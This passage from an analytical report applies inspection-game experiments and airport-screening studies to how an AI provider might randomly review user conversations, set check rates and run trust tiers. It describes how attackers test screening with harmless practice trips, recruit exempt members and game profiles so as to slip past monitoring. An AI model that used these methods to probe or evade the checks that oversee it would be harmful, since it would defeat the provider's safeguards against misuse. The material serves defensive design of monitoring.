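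| Penalty | Check rate needed | Users who misuse, no commitment | Provider's cost per user, no commitment | Provider's cost per user, announced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 2% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.02 |
| 190 | 10% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 90 | 20% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 40% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Impossible | All | 501 | 501 |

In every row where deterrence is possible, the provider's cost with an announced rate is *g*/(*g* + *L*) of its cost without one. Committing to a rate therefore saves the largest share of the cost when the penalty *L* is large compared with the gain *g*.

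Tsebelis doubted that a higher rate could last. He reasoned that if the police patrol more than the equilibrium requires, the public stops speeding, and the police then want to cut back. A provider faces the same temptation when its policy succeeds, because almost every check finds nothing and a manager looking for savings will notice. The announcement deters misuse only if users believe that the provider will keep paying for checks that appear useless.

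It is hard to prove from results alone that checks are taking place. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that hands monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. Few detections could mean that monitoring is intense and people have stopped offending, or that the agent has stopped looking. When different levels of monitoring produce the same count, the authority can only get the agent to choose the lowest level. Raising the expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can get. The pattern reverses if the agent cares strongly about stopping crime.

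Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have a similar problem, because the customer's own security team investigates the alerts. If Anthropic required the customer to spot-check unflagged conversations but could see only how many offenders the customer reported, it would have little evidence that the checks were done. A verified count of completed checks would be better evidence, and so would testing whether the team finds staged cases of misuse that a proper check should catch.

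A provider can publish its check rate without helping attackers, as long as nobody can predict which users it will select. It should draw each check independently. If it reviewed accounts in rotation, a user whose turn had just passed would be safe for a while. If it used up a fixed number of checks early each month, everyone would be safe for the rest of the month. Attackers may also send harmless requests to look for patterns in the checks.

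Providers can deter misuse more easily if users cannot tell when a check has happened. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) assumes silent inspections, which the operator of the inspected site notices only when the inspector raises a false alarm. Reviews of stored AI conversations can be silent in the same way.

### How people behave in laboratory versions of the game

The equilibrium requires each side to work out what the other would do, but people in experiments do this only partly. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments at the University of Leipzig with 196 participants. Participants earned money in a quiz, then spent 30 rounds as either potential thieves or inspectors, making 5,880 decisions in total.

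In each round the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check a potential thief and received 10 for exposing a theft. The fine for an exposed theft rose from 6 points to 25 halfway through the first experiment and fell from 25 to 6 halfway through the second.

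If both sides reasoned perfectly, half of the potential thieves would steal under either fine, and inspectors would check 83 percent of the time under the low fine and 20 percent under the high one. The table compares these predictions with the observed ranges, which cover the middle half of the rounds in each condition.

| Fine and experiment | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Checks predicted | Checks observed |
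|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, first experiment | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 6 points, second experiment | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25 points, first experiment | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25 points, second experiment | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the fine was high, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than his theory predicts. Contrary to the penalty paradox, the higher fine also reduced theft. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters people because their strategic reasoning is limited. In their simulations, the pattern matched agents whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance.

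Under the high fine, checking 20 percent of the time should have been enough to make theft unprofitable. Inspectors checked well above that rate, so theft lost money on average, but a third to a half of potential thieves still stole. Under the low fine, many did not steal even when theft was profitable. People seem to respond to the odds gradually, so a provider would need more than a slim margin above the calculated minimum rate and should expect some misuse even then.

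One important difference is that the participants did not know the overall check rate and had to guess it from their own rounds, so the experiment did not test commitment.

The effect of rewarding compliance depends on who pays the reward. Nosenzo and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging compliance*, compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who follow it. In the standard theory of their game, fines deter violations, and fines were effective in the experiment. The theory also predicts that bonuses encourage violations, because an inspector who pays a bonus after every clean check has made checking more expensive and so will check less. A provider that wants to reward customers for clean reviews should therefore fund the rewards from outside its budget for checks.

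A heavy penalty might also deter misuse by making people think the authority is watching closely. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested this idea online with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points, worth nearly 9 euros, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. This person saw the penalty, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the probability of detection. Another member chose that probability from five levels between 25 and 85 percent, with higher levels costing more. Depending on the version, either a participant set the penalty or a computer drew it at random.

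When a participant had set the penalty, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities when the penalty was heavier. Tsebelis's model predicts the opposite, though these enforcers received no money for catching anyone and may have wanted to protect the donation. The potential takers did not anticipate this pattern, and on average their estimates of the detection probability hardly changed with the penalty. About 34 percent of them expected detection to rise with the penalty, 33 percent expected it to fall, and the rest expected no change or showed no clear pattern.

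Potential takers took the money less often when the penalty was heavier. Friehe and colleagues concluded that heavier penalties may not make people expect detection unless accompanied by credible information about enforcement. The enforcer never announced the detection probability in their experiment, so the results support publishing a check rate only indirectly. They do suggest that a provider cannot rely on users to infer the rate from the severity of its bans.

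### Unknown gains, determined attackers and false alarms

In the example, the provider knows that each user would gain exactly 10 from misuse. In practice, a provider can only guess, and the gain varies between users. Checking 20 percent of users, with a penalty of 90 and a detection rate of 50 percent, deters anyone whose gain is below 10. Doubling the check rate to 40 percent raises that threshold only to 22.5, and checking everyone raises it to 90. A criminal group that expects to steal 500 will not be deterred at any check rate.

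Most users don't want to misuse the service. Avenhaus and Canty (1996) point out in *Inspector Leadership* that in practice the inspected party behaves legally in the vast majority of cases, and suggest that this should influence the inspector.

Suppose only one user in 1,000 is tempted to misuse the service, and each case of misuse causes 1,000 in harm. A random check then costs 1 and prevents an average of 0.5 in harm, so a provider that judged each check separately would make none. Every tempted user would misuse the service, causing an average harm of 1 per user. Announcing a 20 percent check rate would still be worthwhile, because the checks would cost an average of only 0.2 per user, less than the harm they prevented. If fewer than one user in 5,000 were tempted, the checks would cost more than the harm they prevented, unless each case caused much more than 1,000 in harm.

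No penalty will deter some attackers, perhaps because they work for a foreign government or expect to achieve their goal before anyone reacts. Checking these attackers is useful only for catching them. At a 20 percent check rate and a 50 percent detection rate, a provider would catch a single act of misuse one time in ten. Random checks of all users are worthwhile for this purpose alone only if such attackers make up at least 0.2 percent of users. Below that level, the provider would do better to focus its reviewers on suspicious activity and keep random checks for users it can deter.

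The example assumes that a check happens early enough to prevent the harm and deprive the user of the gain. If the provider instead reviews stored conversations, say, two weeks later, when the attack is over, the review can still deter misuse because the user expects the penalty. But the user now keeps the gain, so the required rate of checking rises slightly, from 20 percent to 22 percent. Commitment also becomes more important, since the provider has no immediate reason to carry out a check that prevents nothing.

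The simple game leaves out false alarms. Avenhaus and Canty note that both sides want to avoid them, so the interests of inspector and inspected are not entirely opposed. If 5 percent of checks on honest users produce a false alarm, a provider that checks 20 percent of a million users without committing to a rate flags about 10,000 honest people and about 200 who are misusing the service. If the provider announces a rate that successfully deters misuse, nearly all the flags are false.

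False alarms also weaken deterrence, because users can be punished even if they are honest. If the provider punished every flagged user without review, the required check rate in the example would rise from 20 percent to about 22 percent, and thousands of honest customers would lose their accounts. If people confirm each flag first, fewer honest customers are punished, but each check costs more.

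## What happens when attackers learn who is exempt and try to join them?

The inspection game has one kind of user and one check rate. If an organisation checks some people less than others, an attacker can avoid the average rate by finding out who is checked less, then recruiting one of those people or becoming one. Most research on this problem concerns American airports. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials and academics argued over whether a computer should choose which passengers guards search thoroughly.

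The airport systems in that argument used profiles to select a few people for extra searches and gave everyone else the basic check. A trust tier instead selects people for fewer checks. In both cases, some people face less scrutiny than others, and an attacker would want to be among those who face less.

### Testing the system with harmless trips

In the late 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration and Northwest Airlines developed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system, or CAPS. It gave each passenger a threat score by comparing airline data on their ticket purchases with a secret profile of past terrorists. The passengers with the highest scores on each flight, plus a few chosen at random, received extra scrutiny.

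The government kept the profile secret, but it could not hide the result. As Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, pointed out, passengers know whether a guard has unpacked their bags, questioned them or sent them to a separate line. A terrorist group can use this knowledge as follows:

1. The group sends a member on a flight with no weapon and no intention of causing harm.
2. If guards single that person out, the group sends someone else.
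3. It continues until it finds a member who repeatedly gets through with only the basic check.
4. It sends that member on the real attack.

Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. If it chooses them all at random, any member of a terrorist group has an 8 percent chance of being searched, however many practice trips the group makes. If it instead chooses 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random, the group can use practice trips to find a member whom the profile never selects, and that member has only a 2 percent chance of being searched. The profile may still catch many individual terrorists, but a group can get around it with just one member it doesn't select.

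Chakrabarti and Strauss then estimated how often guards would arrest an attacker who was carrying a weapon. They arbitrarily assumed that a thorough search succeeds 75 percent of the time and a basic check 25 percent. The table shows their results and one case they did not calculate, in which the attacker makes no practice trips and has a 50 percent chance of being selected by the profile.

| System | Chance of a thorough search | Chance of arrest |
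|---|---|---|
| 8% chosen at random | 8% | 29% |
| 6% by profile and 2% at random, after unlimited practice trips | 2% | 26% |
| The same profile, with no practice trips | 52% | 51% |
| 8% chosen at random, with a basic check that succeeds 40% of the time | 8% | 42.8% |

The profile does three percentage points worse than random selection against an attacker who has made practice trips, and 22 points better against one who hasn't. On these figures, the airport should abandon its profile only if nearly nine in ten attackers would test the system thoroughly first. That could happen if most attackers belong to well-organised groups. Chakrabarti and Strauss cited press reports that the September 11 hijackers had rehearsed on the same flights they later seized.

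Unlimited practice trips are unrealistic, so the two also simulated how many a group would need. One trip proved little under CAPS, because the system ranked passengers against others on the same flight, and a member who escaped notice on one flight might have one of the highest scores on the next. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile quality and number of trips. When the group required a member to complete four trips without extra scrutiny, the profile did worse than random selection. With six, the threat score was useless. More accurate profiles made little difference, because a good profile mainly forces the group to try more members before it finds a suitable one.

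They advised abandoning CAPS or hiding its decisions. Hiding them is easy with checked luggage, because staff can put a suspect's suitcase through a slower, more detailed scanner out of sight. For passengers, they suggested a single machine containing both a metal detector and an X-ray scanner, which an officer could discreetly switch on. Such secrecy can fail. PreCheck, a later American programme that gives some frequent fliers a quicker check, was designed so that members would not learn which check they would get until staff scanned their boarding passes at the airport. According to RAND's *Fake Boarding Pass Fears Inflated* (2012), passengers used free applications to decode the passes beforehand.

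The basic check is much harder to test. To find out whether an X-ray machine detects a particular bomb, the group has to send someone through with the bomb, and guards will arrest that person if the machine detects it.

### When a practice trip discourages the attacker

Chakrabarti and Strauss took it for granted that the group would attack in the end. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that a group might cancel its plans if a practice trip went badly. Their model has five quantities:

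- *C* is the chance that the profile marks the attacker as high-risk, which leads to a thorough search.
- *r* is the share of low-risk passengers whom the airport picks at random for a thorough search.
- *p*₁ is the chance that the basic check stops an armed attacker.
- *p*₂ is the chance that a thorough search, which includes the basic check, does so.
- *T* is the attacker's threshold, the lowest chance of success they will accept.

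An attacker who goes ahead succeeds with probability

(1 − *C*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁) + (*C* + (1 − *C*)*r*)(1 − *p*₂).

The first part covers attackers who get only the basic check, and the second covers those who get a thorough search.

In one example, an airport's basic check stops 20 percent of armed attackers and its thorough search stops 85 percent. The profile has a 60 percent chance of marking a lone attacker as high-risk, and the airport makes no random searches. The attacker wants at least a 25 percent chance of success.

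Without a practice trip, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of facing a thorough search, which they would pass 15 percent of the time, and a 40 percent chance of facing a basic check, which they would pass 80 percent of the time. Their overall chance of getting through is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80, or 41 percent. That is above the threshold, so they go ahead with the attack.

Now suppose the attacker makes a practice trip first. If guards search them thoroughly, the attacker learns that a real attempt would have only a 15 percent chance of success and gives up. If guards don't, the attacker learns that the chance is 80 percent and goes ahead. The attacker has a 40 percent chance of avoiding a thorough search, so the overall probability of a successful attack is 0.40 × 0.80, or 32 percent. This is nine points lower than without the practice trip, because the attacker no longer makes the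 attempts that would have succeeded despite a thorough search.

This shows that practice trips don't always help attackers, but the example has only one attacker, while *Carnival Booth* concerns groups. If two members make practice trips and the profile scores them independently, the chance of finding at least one low-risk member rises from 40 to 64 percent. The group's chance of success is then 51 percent, higher than if nobody had practised. With five members it is 74 percent.

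Martonosi and Barnett objected to treating the members' scores as independent, because this in effect assumes that intelligence services cannot recognise links between dangerous people. If the profile always gives everyone in the group the same rating, adding members does not help the group, and its chance of success stays at 32 percent. Martonosi (2005), in *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, had already modelled the cases between these two extremes, where a group whose first members have all been searched can conclude that the next one probably will be too. With the numbers from the example, practice trips reduce the danger only if the group has less than about a 51 percent chance of finding a low-risk member. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the people running the system can tell that several applicants or passengers belong together.

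It also depends on whether attackers give up. An attacker with a threshold of zero goes ahead whatever happened on the practice trip, so a lone attacker of this kind keeps the original 41 percent chance. Martonosi noted that researchers had estimated drug smugglers' thresholds by interviewing them, but that hardly any comparable data existed for terrorists.

The threshold corresponds to the gains and penalties in the inspection game. For the user in that example, misuse is worthwhile only if the chance of escaping detection is above 90 percent. A user with a threshold of 25 percent is far bolder, and gains three times as much from success as they lose from failure.

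### Stopping an attacker who knows they are low-risk

Once a practice trip has shown that an attacker is low-risk, *C* is zero for that person and only random selection can lead to a thorough search. In Martonosi and Barnett's example, the attacker's chance of success is then

(1 − *r*) × 0.80 + *r* × 0.15 = 0.80 − 0.65*r*.

To bring this below the 25 percent threshold, the airport would have to search about 85 percent of low-risk passengers at random. The profile would then have almost no purpose, because nearly everyone would get a thorough search.

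Low rates of random checks make little difference to such an attacker. The 2 percent rate from *Carnival Booth* would leave them a 78.7 percent chance of success, and the 8 percent rate 74.8 percent. But a more cautious attacker who insisted on at least a 75 percent chance would go ahead at the lower rate and not at the higher one.

Martonosi and Barnett concluded that airports might gain more by improving the basic check that everyone goes through. When few passengers get random searches, the chance that security stops an armed attacker is approximately

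*p*₁ + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*C*.

They made what they called "mildly educated" guesses for the three values: a basic check that stops 20 percent of attackers, a thorough search that stops 50 percent, and a profile that selects half of attackers for the thorough search. With these values, security stops 35 percent of attackers. The table shows three ways the airport could raise this to 40 percent.

| What the airport improves | Improvement needed |
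|---|---|
| The basic check, with the thorough search improving equally | 5 points |
| Only the extra part of the thorough search | 10 points |
| The profile's chance of selecting an attacker | About 17 points |

Improving the basic check helps most because the check applies to everyone, including attackers whom the profile misses. The size of the advantage depends on the thorough search improving by the same amount, which is plausible if it includes the basic check. If the thorough search stayed at 50 percent, a five-point improvement in the basic check would stop only 2.5 points more attackers. But against an attacker who already knows that the profile rates them low-risk, improving the basic check has almost its full effect, while a better profile doesn't help.

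The formula doesn't include costs, and a better scanner for every passenger may cost far more than a better profile. Modest improvements to the basic check also wouldn't deter the bold attacker from the earlier example. To do that without random searches, the check would have to stop 75 percent of attackers, up from 20 percent.

Deterrence can still multiply the effect of a small improvement in security. Martonosi and Barnett supposed that the lowest chance of success attackers will accept is spread evenly between 25 and 75 percent. When security stops 35 percent of attempts, an attempt has a 65 percent chance of success, which is too low for a fifth of attackers. The probability that an attacker both goes ahead and succeeds is then 0.8 × 0.65, or 52 percent. When security stops 40 percent, three in ten attackers give up and that probability falls to 0.7 × 0.60, or 42 percent, so a five-point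 improvement in security reduces successful attacks by ten points.

The two sides agree on this practical question. *Carnival Booth* calculates that improving the basic check from 25 to 40 percent raises the chance of arrest by almost 14 points, far more than the three-point difference between random selection and a thoroughly tested profile.

### Problems with random selection

Attackers cannot learn in advance whom a random draw will pick, but they may be able to leave once they are picked. In July 2005 New York police began random bag searches at subway entrances, and the police commissioner said that passengers were free to "turn around and leave". The security writer Bruce Schneier (2005), in *Searching Bags in Subways*, objected that an attacker could leave and come back through another entrance.

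If attackers can leave when selected and try again, a higher check rate only delays them. When police select 20 percent of passengers at every entrance, an attacker needs an average of 1.25 attempts to get in without a search. Even at 85 percent, the attacker needs fewer than seven on average. Schneier still considered random searches more effective than profiling, although he doubted that the subway searches would provide much security or that police would choose people truly at random.

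The same weakness appears if people learn of their selection before they reach the checkpoint. Matt Blaze (2003), a computer security researcher, raised this possibility in an email, *Delta CAPPS-2 watch*. US airlines printed a code on the boarding passes of passengers due for extra screening. Blaze did not know whether the same system also chose the random selectees, but if it did, they too could tell from their boarding passes that they would be screened. To prevent this, guards can select people only after they can no longer leave, or follow up on anyone who withdraws. A review of stored AI conversations avoids this problem because the user has already acted.

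After a passenger tried to blow up a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, the US Transportation Security Administration began to emphasise unpredictable screening. Blaze then made a broader objection in *Fighting Terror with Uncertainty*, arguing that random checks work on tax cheats, fare dodgers and smugglers because the authorities can make the penalty for getting caught severe enough to deter even people they never check. A group willing to sacrifice its members isn't deterred this way. It can prepare several attackers for the lightest check they might meet and accept that guards will catch some. If each of three attackers has a 50 percent chance of meeting a stricter check that would certainly stop them, there is still an 87.5 percent chance that at least one gets through.

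Blaze argued that such a group could benefit even when one of its attackers is caught. After finding one bomb through a random check, the authorities would not know how many others had passed through the lighter check, and might have to ground all flights. He proposed instead working out what it takes to bring down an aircraft and checking everyone reliably for that, as with the limit on liquids passengers may carry. This also supports a strong basic check, but the argument applies only to attackers who lose little when they fail.

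Random selection also allows a group to send its best people. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) models an attacker who chooses what type of person to send and a defender who chooses which type to search. A search always stops the attack, but some types are more likely than others to succeed if they aren't searched. Suppose that, when not searched, trained supporters succeed 80 percent of the time and inexperienced recruits 40 percent. If guards search each type half the time, the group will send trained supporters and succeed 40 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.80).

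The guards can do better by searching trained supporters two-thirds of the time. The group then has a 27 percent chance of success whichever type it sends. In equilibrium, the group sends recruits two-thirds of the time, so the guards mostly search the type they are less likely to meet. An observer who saw only these choices might conclude that the profile was badly wrong, although neither side could do better by choosing differently.

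Holt and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory with participants playing for money. The results broadly matched its prediction, except that defenders searched the more dangerous types even more often than they should have. This is a reason not to judge a profile only by where it finds attackers, because an effective profile pushes them elsewhere.

Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues (2013), in *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, were more favourable to profiling than Chakrabarti and Strauss were in *Carnival Booth*. They compared an airport that scans everyone and physically inspects those who set off the scanner with two arrangements that also use a profile. Even when attackers could change their attributes and behaviour to fool the profile, using it in the best way did at least as well as not using one, as measured by total cost, attackers detected and honest passengers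 inspected. *Carnival Booth* fixes the division between profile-based and random searches in advance. An operator who expects attackers to cheat can choose a different division, and can give the profile less weight as it becomes easier to fool.

### Moving effort from trusted travellers to everyone else

Trusted-traveller programmes have a different rationale from profiles. They vet applicants, give members a lighter check and use the time saved to search everyone else more carefully. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011) modelled whether such a programme could improve security even when attackers tried to exploit it.

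They needed a rule connecting the effort guards spend on a passenger with the chance of finding a weapon. They took one from the mathematical theory of search:

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*),

where *P* is the detection rate, *t* is the effort per passenger and *e* is about 2.718. The units of effort are arbitrary. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the first minute of a search finds more than the tenth.

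Suppose airport guards detect 60 percent of armed attackers when they screen everyone equally. The airport then gives half of all travellers trusted status and halves the effort it spends on each of them. Because the two groups are equal in size, shifting the saved effort to the other travellers gives each of them 50 percent more than before.

| Traveller | Effort per person | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
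| Everyone, before the programme | 0.92 | 60% |
| Trusted travellers | 0.46 | 37% |
| Everyone else | 1.37 | 75% |

If no attackers become trusted, about 25 in 100 get through, compared with 40 without the programme. If attackers were divided equally between the lines, about 44 in 100 would get through, because detection falls by 23 percentage points in the trusted line and rises by only 15 in the ordinary line, where extra effort has diminishing returns. The programme stops helping when about 39 percent of attackers are in the trusted line. Its value therefore depends on vetting that excludes attackers more reliably than it excludes the public.

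Jackson and colleagues examined many combinations of vetting quality, participation and attacker behaviour. In one set, guards initially detect 80 percent of attackers, so 20 out of 100 get through. Vetting rejects 70 percent of the attackers who apply and 20 percent of the honest applicants. The table gives some of their results for how many attackers get through.

| Travel by people who apply | No attackers apply | 25% of attackers apply | 50% apply | All apply |
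|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 14.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |

In the best case, the programme more than halves the number of successful attackers, to 8.9. It works best when many honest people join, because each new member frees some effort for the ordinary line. A small programme frees little effort, and a few attackers among its members are enough to cancel the benefit.

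The detection curve implies that a small reduction in checks on trusted travellers helps if the share of attackers who become trusted is lower than the share of ordinary travel that does. When half the public applies and vetting rejects a fifth of them, 40 percent of ordinary travel becomes trusted. If all attackers apply and vetting rejects 70 percent, 30 percent of attackers become trusted. The programme therefore helps slightly, which is why the last figure in the table is 19.6 and not 20.

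The table shows best-case results, because the researchers chose the reduction in checks that worked best in each case. An airport could do that only if it knew how many attackers were applying. In the 19.6 case, the best reduction is only about 16 percent. If the airport had expected few attackers to apply and cut checks on trusted travellers by 75 percent, about 26 would get through instead of 20. Jackson and colleagues therefore advised designing programmes for conditions in which any permitted reduction would improve on the original system.

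Better vetting widens the range of those conditions. If half the public applies and all attackers do, vetting that rejects 90 percent of attackers and only 10 percent of honest applicants reduces the number of attackers who get through from 19.6 to 13.3. Most of the improvement comes from rejecting more attackers, because rejecting fewer honest people only slightly increases the effort available for the ordinary line.

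### Three ways into the trusted line

The table covers attackers who apply for membership. In the model, rejected attackers face no penalty and join the ordinary line, much like the subway passenger who can turn around and leave, so applying is attractive even when the odds are poor. Jackson and colleagues suggested attaching greater consequences to a failed application. In-person interviews might deter attackers, as might investigating their associates, which could expose the rest of the group. Arresting some applicants and publicising the arrests could deter others. These measures may also discourage honest travellers, whose participation the programme needs.

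An attacker can also use an honest member. They might hide a weapon in the member's luggage, as Nezar Hindawi did with his girlfriend's in 1986, or threaten the member's family. Better vetting would not prevent this, because the member is harmless and would correctly pass. Only a check at the time of travel can detect the weapon, or perhaps signs of stress in the person carrying it.

For this reason, Jackson and colleagues never let checks on trusted travellers fall below 25 percent of the original effort, a figure they called arbitrary but reasonable. A line with no checks would also let attackers bring much larger weapons. At the 25 percent minimum, guards who originally detected 80 percent of attackers would still detect about 33 percent in the trusted line. A quarter of the effort keeps more than a quarter of the detection rate because the early part of a search is the most productive.

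In RAND's model, the minimum is a light check on every trusted traveller, whereas a minimum check rate gives some of them a full check at random. For the same effort, full checks on a random quarter of trusted travellers would detect 20 percent of attackers, compared with 33 percent for light checks on all of them. Light checks have this advantage only if guards can do a quarter of a check. Many checks are closer to all or nothing, as when an airport either uses a particular scanner or doesn't. The researchers also suggested varying the remaining checks at random, which might allow a lower minimum because attackers could not prepare for a particular level of checking.

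In the last route, a member becomes an attacker after joining, through recruitment or a change of views. Even if the original vetting was right, the airport has to repeat it. A fixed annual review gives a member up to a year to plan an attack. Jackson and colleagues considered six months of undetected membership long enough to cause concern, and proposed one or two extra reviews a year at unpredictable times, which they acknowledged might double or triple the cost of vetting each member. Some existing American background-check programmes repeated their checks every five years, and others never did.

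### What both sides assume

Critics and supporters of selective screening both assumed that attackers know a lot about it. In *Carnival Booth*, attackers can recognise extra scrutiny and remember who received it. Martonosi and Barnett assume that attackers can also accurately estimate how well each check works. A real attacker might misjudge this and give up on a promising plan, or go ahead with a hopeless one.

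The studies differed most in their assumptions about what attackers do when the odds are bad. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that attackers keep searching for a suitable member and have enough patience, money and variety among their recruits to find one. Martonosi and Barnett allowed attackers to quit, but did not count any harm they might then do elsewhere. In the RAND model, attackers keep coming to the checkpoint even when guards would detect more than 90 percent of them, so Jackson and colleagues described their results as a best case. A deterred attacker might instead take a job at the airport and gain access to secure areas after a modest background check.

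Everyone in the debate assumed that attackers could practise at almost no risk. A passenger with no weapon has committed no offence, so guards have no reason to arrest them. Practising would be much less useful if the authorities could connect several suspicious trips to one group, or if a failed application led to an investigation.

The supporters' case also depends on how airports use the effort they save. Jackson and colleagues assumed that airports would spend all of it on the ordinary line. Take the case in the table where half the public and half the attackers apply, and suppose the airport makes the full 75 percent reduction. About 18 attackers get through if the airport moves the saved effort to the ordinary line, and about 27 if it cuts its budget instead. Without the programme, 20 would get through.

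Governments keep the detection rates of real checkpoints secret, so none of these models used measured rates. Chakrabarti and Strauss chose their rates, Martonosi and Barnett guessed theirs, and Jackson and colleagues tried a range. The models are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting how many attackers would get through.

Jackson and colleagues measured success by the total number of attackers who get through either line, but the public might judge a programme differently. An attack by someone the government had vetted and let through could end a programme even if it had reduced that total. Jackson and colleagues warned that such a programme may not be viable unless policymakers are prepared to defend it after such an attack.

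## How should checks be divided among users of different risk?

A provider that can review only a few of its users will want to focus on the riskier ones. How much it should focus on them depends on whether wrongdoers can change their risk group, and the calculation is simplest if they can't.

### The square-root rule

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) considers a population with exactly one wrongdoer. An authority knows how likely each person is to be the wrongdoer. It checks people at random, one at a time, and keeps no record of whom it has cleared, so it may check the same person several times. Press asks how the authority should divide its checks among people to find the wrongdoer in the fewest checks on average.

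Let *w* be the probability that a given person is the wrongdoer, and *s* the share of all checks that fall on that person. If the wrongdoer gets one check in 400, the authority will need 400 checks on average to reach them. In general it needs 1/*s* checks on average, so the overall average number of checks is the sum of *w*/*s* across the population.

Giving someone a slightly larger share lowers this sum at a rate of *w*/*s*². If that rate were higher for one person than for others, the authority could lower the sum further by moving some checks to that person. The rate is therefore equal for everyone at the best division, so *s* is proportional to the square root of *w*. The blog post *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* (2012) derives the same result with calculus. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives the example of someone nine times as likely as the average traveller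 to be a terrorist, who would get three times as many screenings.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are each nine times as likely to be the wrongdoer as any of the other 900. The wrongdoer is then equally likely to be in either group.

| How the provider divides its checks | Average checks to find a high-risk wrongdoer | Average checks to find a low-risk wrongdoer | Overall average |
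|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| By the square root of risk | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| High-risk users only | 100 | Never found | No finite average |

Checking users in proportion to risk is no better than ignoring risk, because the provider keeps rechecking the same innocent high-risk users. Checking in proportion to the square root of risk takes a fifth fewer checks than either method. If the provider exempts the 900 low-risk users, it finds a high-risk wrongdoer quickly but has a 50 percent chance of never finding the wrongdoer. The provider therefore has to keep some chance of checking every user who might be the wrongdoer, even if that user's risk is small. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) excludes such exemptions from its models for this reason.

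The saving depends on good estimates of risk. If all 1,000 users were actually equally risky, the square-root rule would need 1,120 checks on average, and checking in proportion to the supposed risk would need 1,640. Press himself preferred to check everyone at the same rate. In UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), he called this approach "robust against false assumptions" and easy to run.

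Unlike Press's airport checkpoint, an AI provider can remember whom it has cleared. If it checked each user once, starting with the riskiest, it would find the wrongdoer after about 300 checks on average. But a clean review is weak evidence of what a user will do a month later, so the provider has to recheck users it has already cleared. The faster clean reviews go out of date, the more the provider's situation resembles the checkpoint's.

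Reviews also miss some misuse, and Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that when the detection rate *d* varies between people, each person's share of checks should be proportional to the square root of *w*/*d*. Suppose the 900 low-risk users are vetted security testers, whose honest work looks much like an attack, and a review recognises only a quarter of the misuse among them. If reviews of the 100 high-risk users never miss misuse, each high-risk user should get 1.5 times as many checks as a tester, instead of three times as many. Low risk is therefore a weaker reason to check a trusted group less often when its misuse is hard to recognise.

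### When the wrongdoer needs only one chance

Press minimised the time it takes to find someone who passes through checkpoints repeatedly. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that a terrorist with a bomb passes through only once. The goal is then to minimise the chance that the attacker escapes on that occasion, which means checking the riskiest people first until the checks run out.

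In Meng's example, one of 880 passengers is a terrorist, and the airport can search 220 passengers. Forty passengers each have a 1 percent chance of being the terrorist, 200 have a 0.25 percent chance, and the remaining 640 have about a 0.016 percent chance. The square-root rule searches all of the first 40, half of the 200 and an eighth of the rest. The last column extends the example to a wrongdoer who has to pass 20 times, with the same search rates each time.

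| Whom the airport searches | Chance of escape, one passage | Chance of escape, 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the same rate of 25% | 75% | 0.3% |
| By the square root of risk | 34% | 0.7% |
| The same 220 riskiest people every time | 15% | 15% |

Searching only the riskiest people is by far the best policy for a single passage, but by far the worst for 20, because it effectively exempts everyone else. Meng found that as the number of passages grows, the best plan approaches a uniform rate. In this example, the best plan would still cut the chance of escape to less than a third of the chance under uniform checking, but the airport would need to know everyone's risk precisely, which uniform checking doesn't require.

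Misuse of AI services can continue for months or consist of a single request. A long-running advertising fraud gives the provider many chances to select the offending account for a random check. Someone who needs one dangerous answer gives it only one chance, and no affordable rate of random checks makes up for that. Filters that run on every request suit such cases better.

Meng also warned that terrorists may game any strategy that treats people unequally. Neither Meng's calculation nor Press's allows for this, since both take each person's risk as given.

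### What it costs to become trusted

A trust tier lets an attacker choose between being an ordinary user and trying to become a trusted one. The inspection game described earlier can be extended to include that choice, using a simple derivation that does not come from the literature.

As before, *g* is the gain from misuse, *L* the penalty and *d* the detection rate. Let *k* be what it costs an attacker to get into the trusted tier, and *p* the check rate there. The attacker pays *k* whatever happens afterwards, so joining the tier in order to misuse the service brings an average of

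*g* − *k* − *p* × *d*(*g* + *L*).

The provider deters the attacker if this is zero or less, which requires

*p* ≥ (*g* − *k*) / (*d*(*g* + *L*)).

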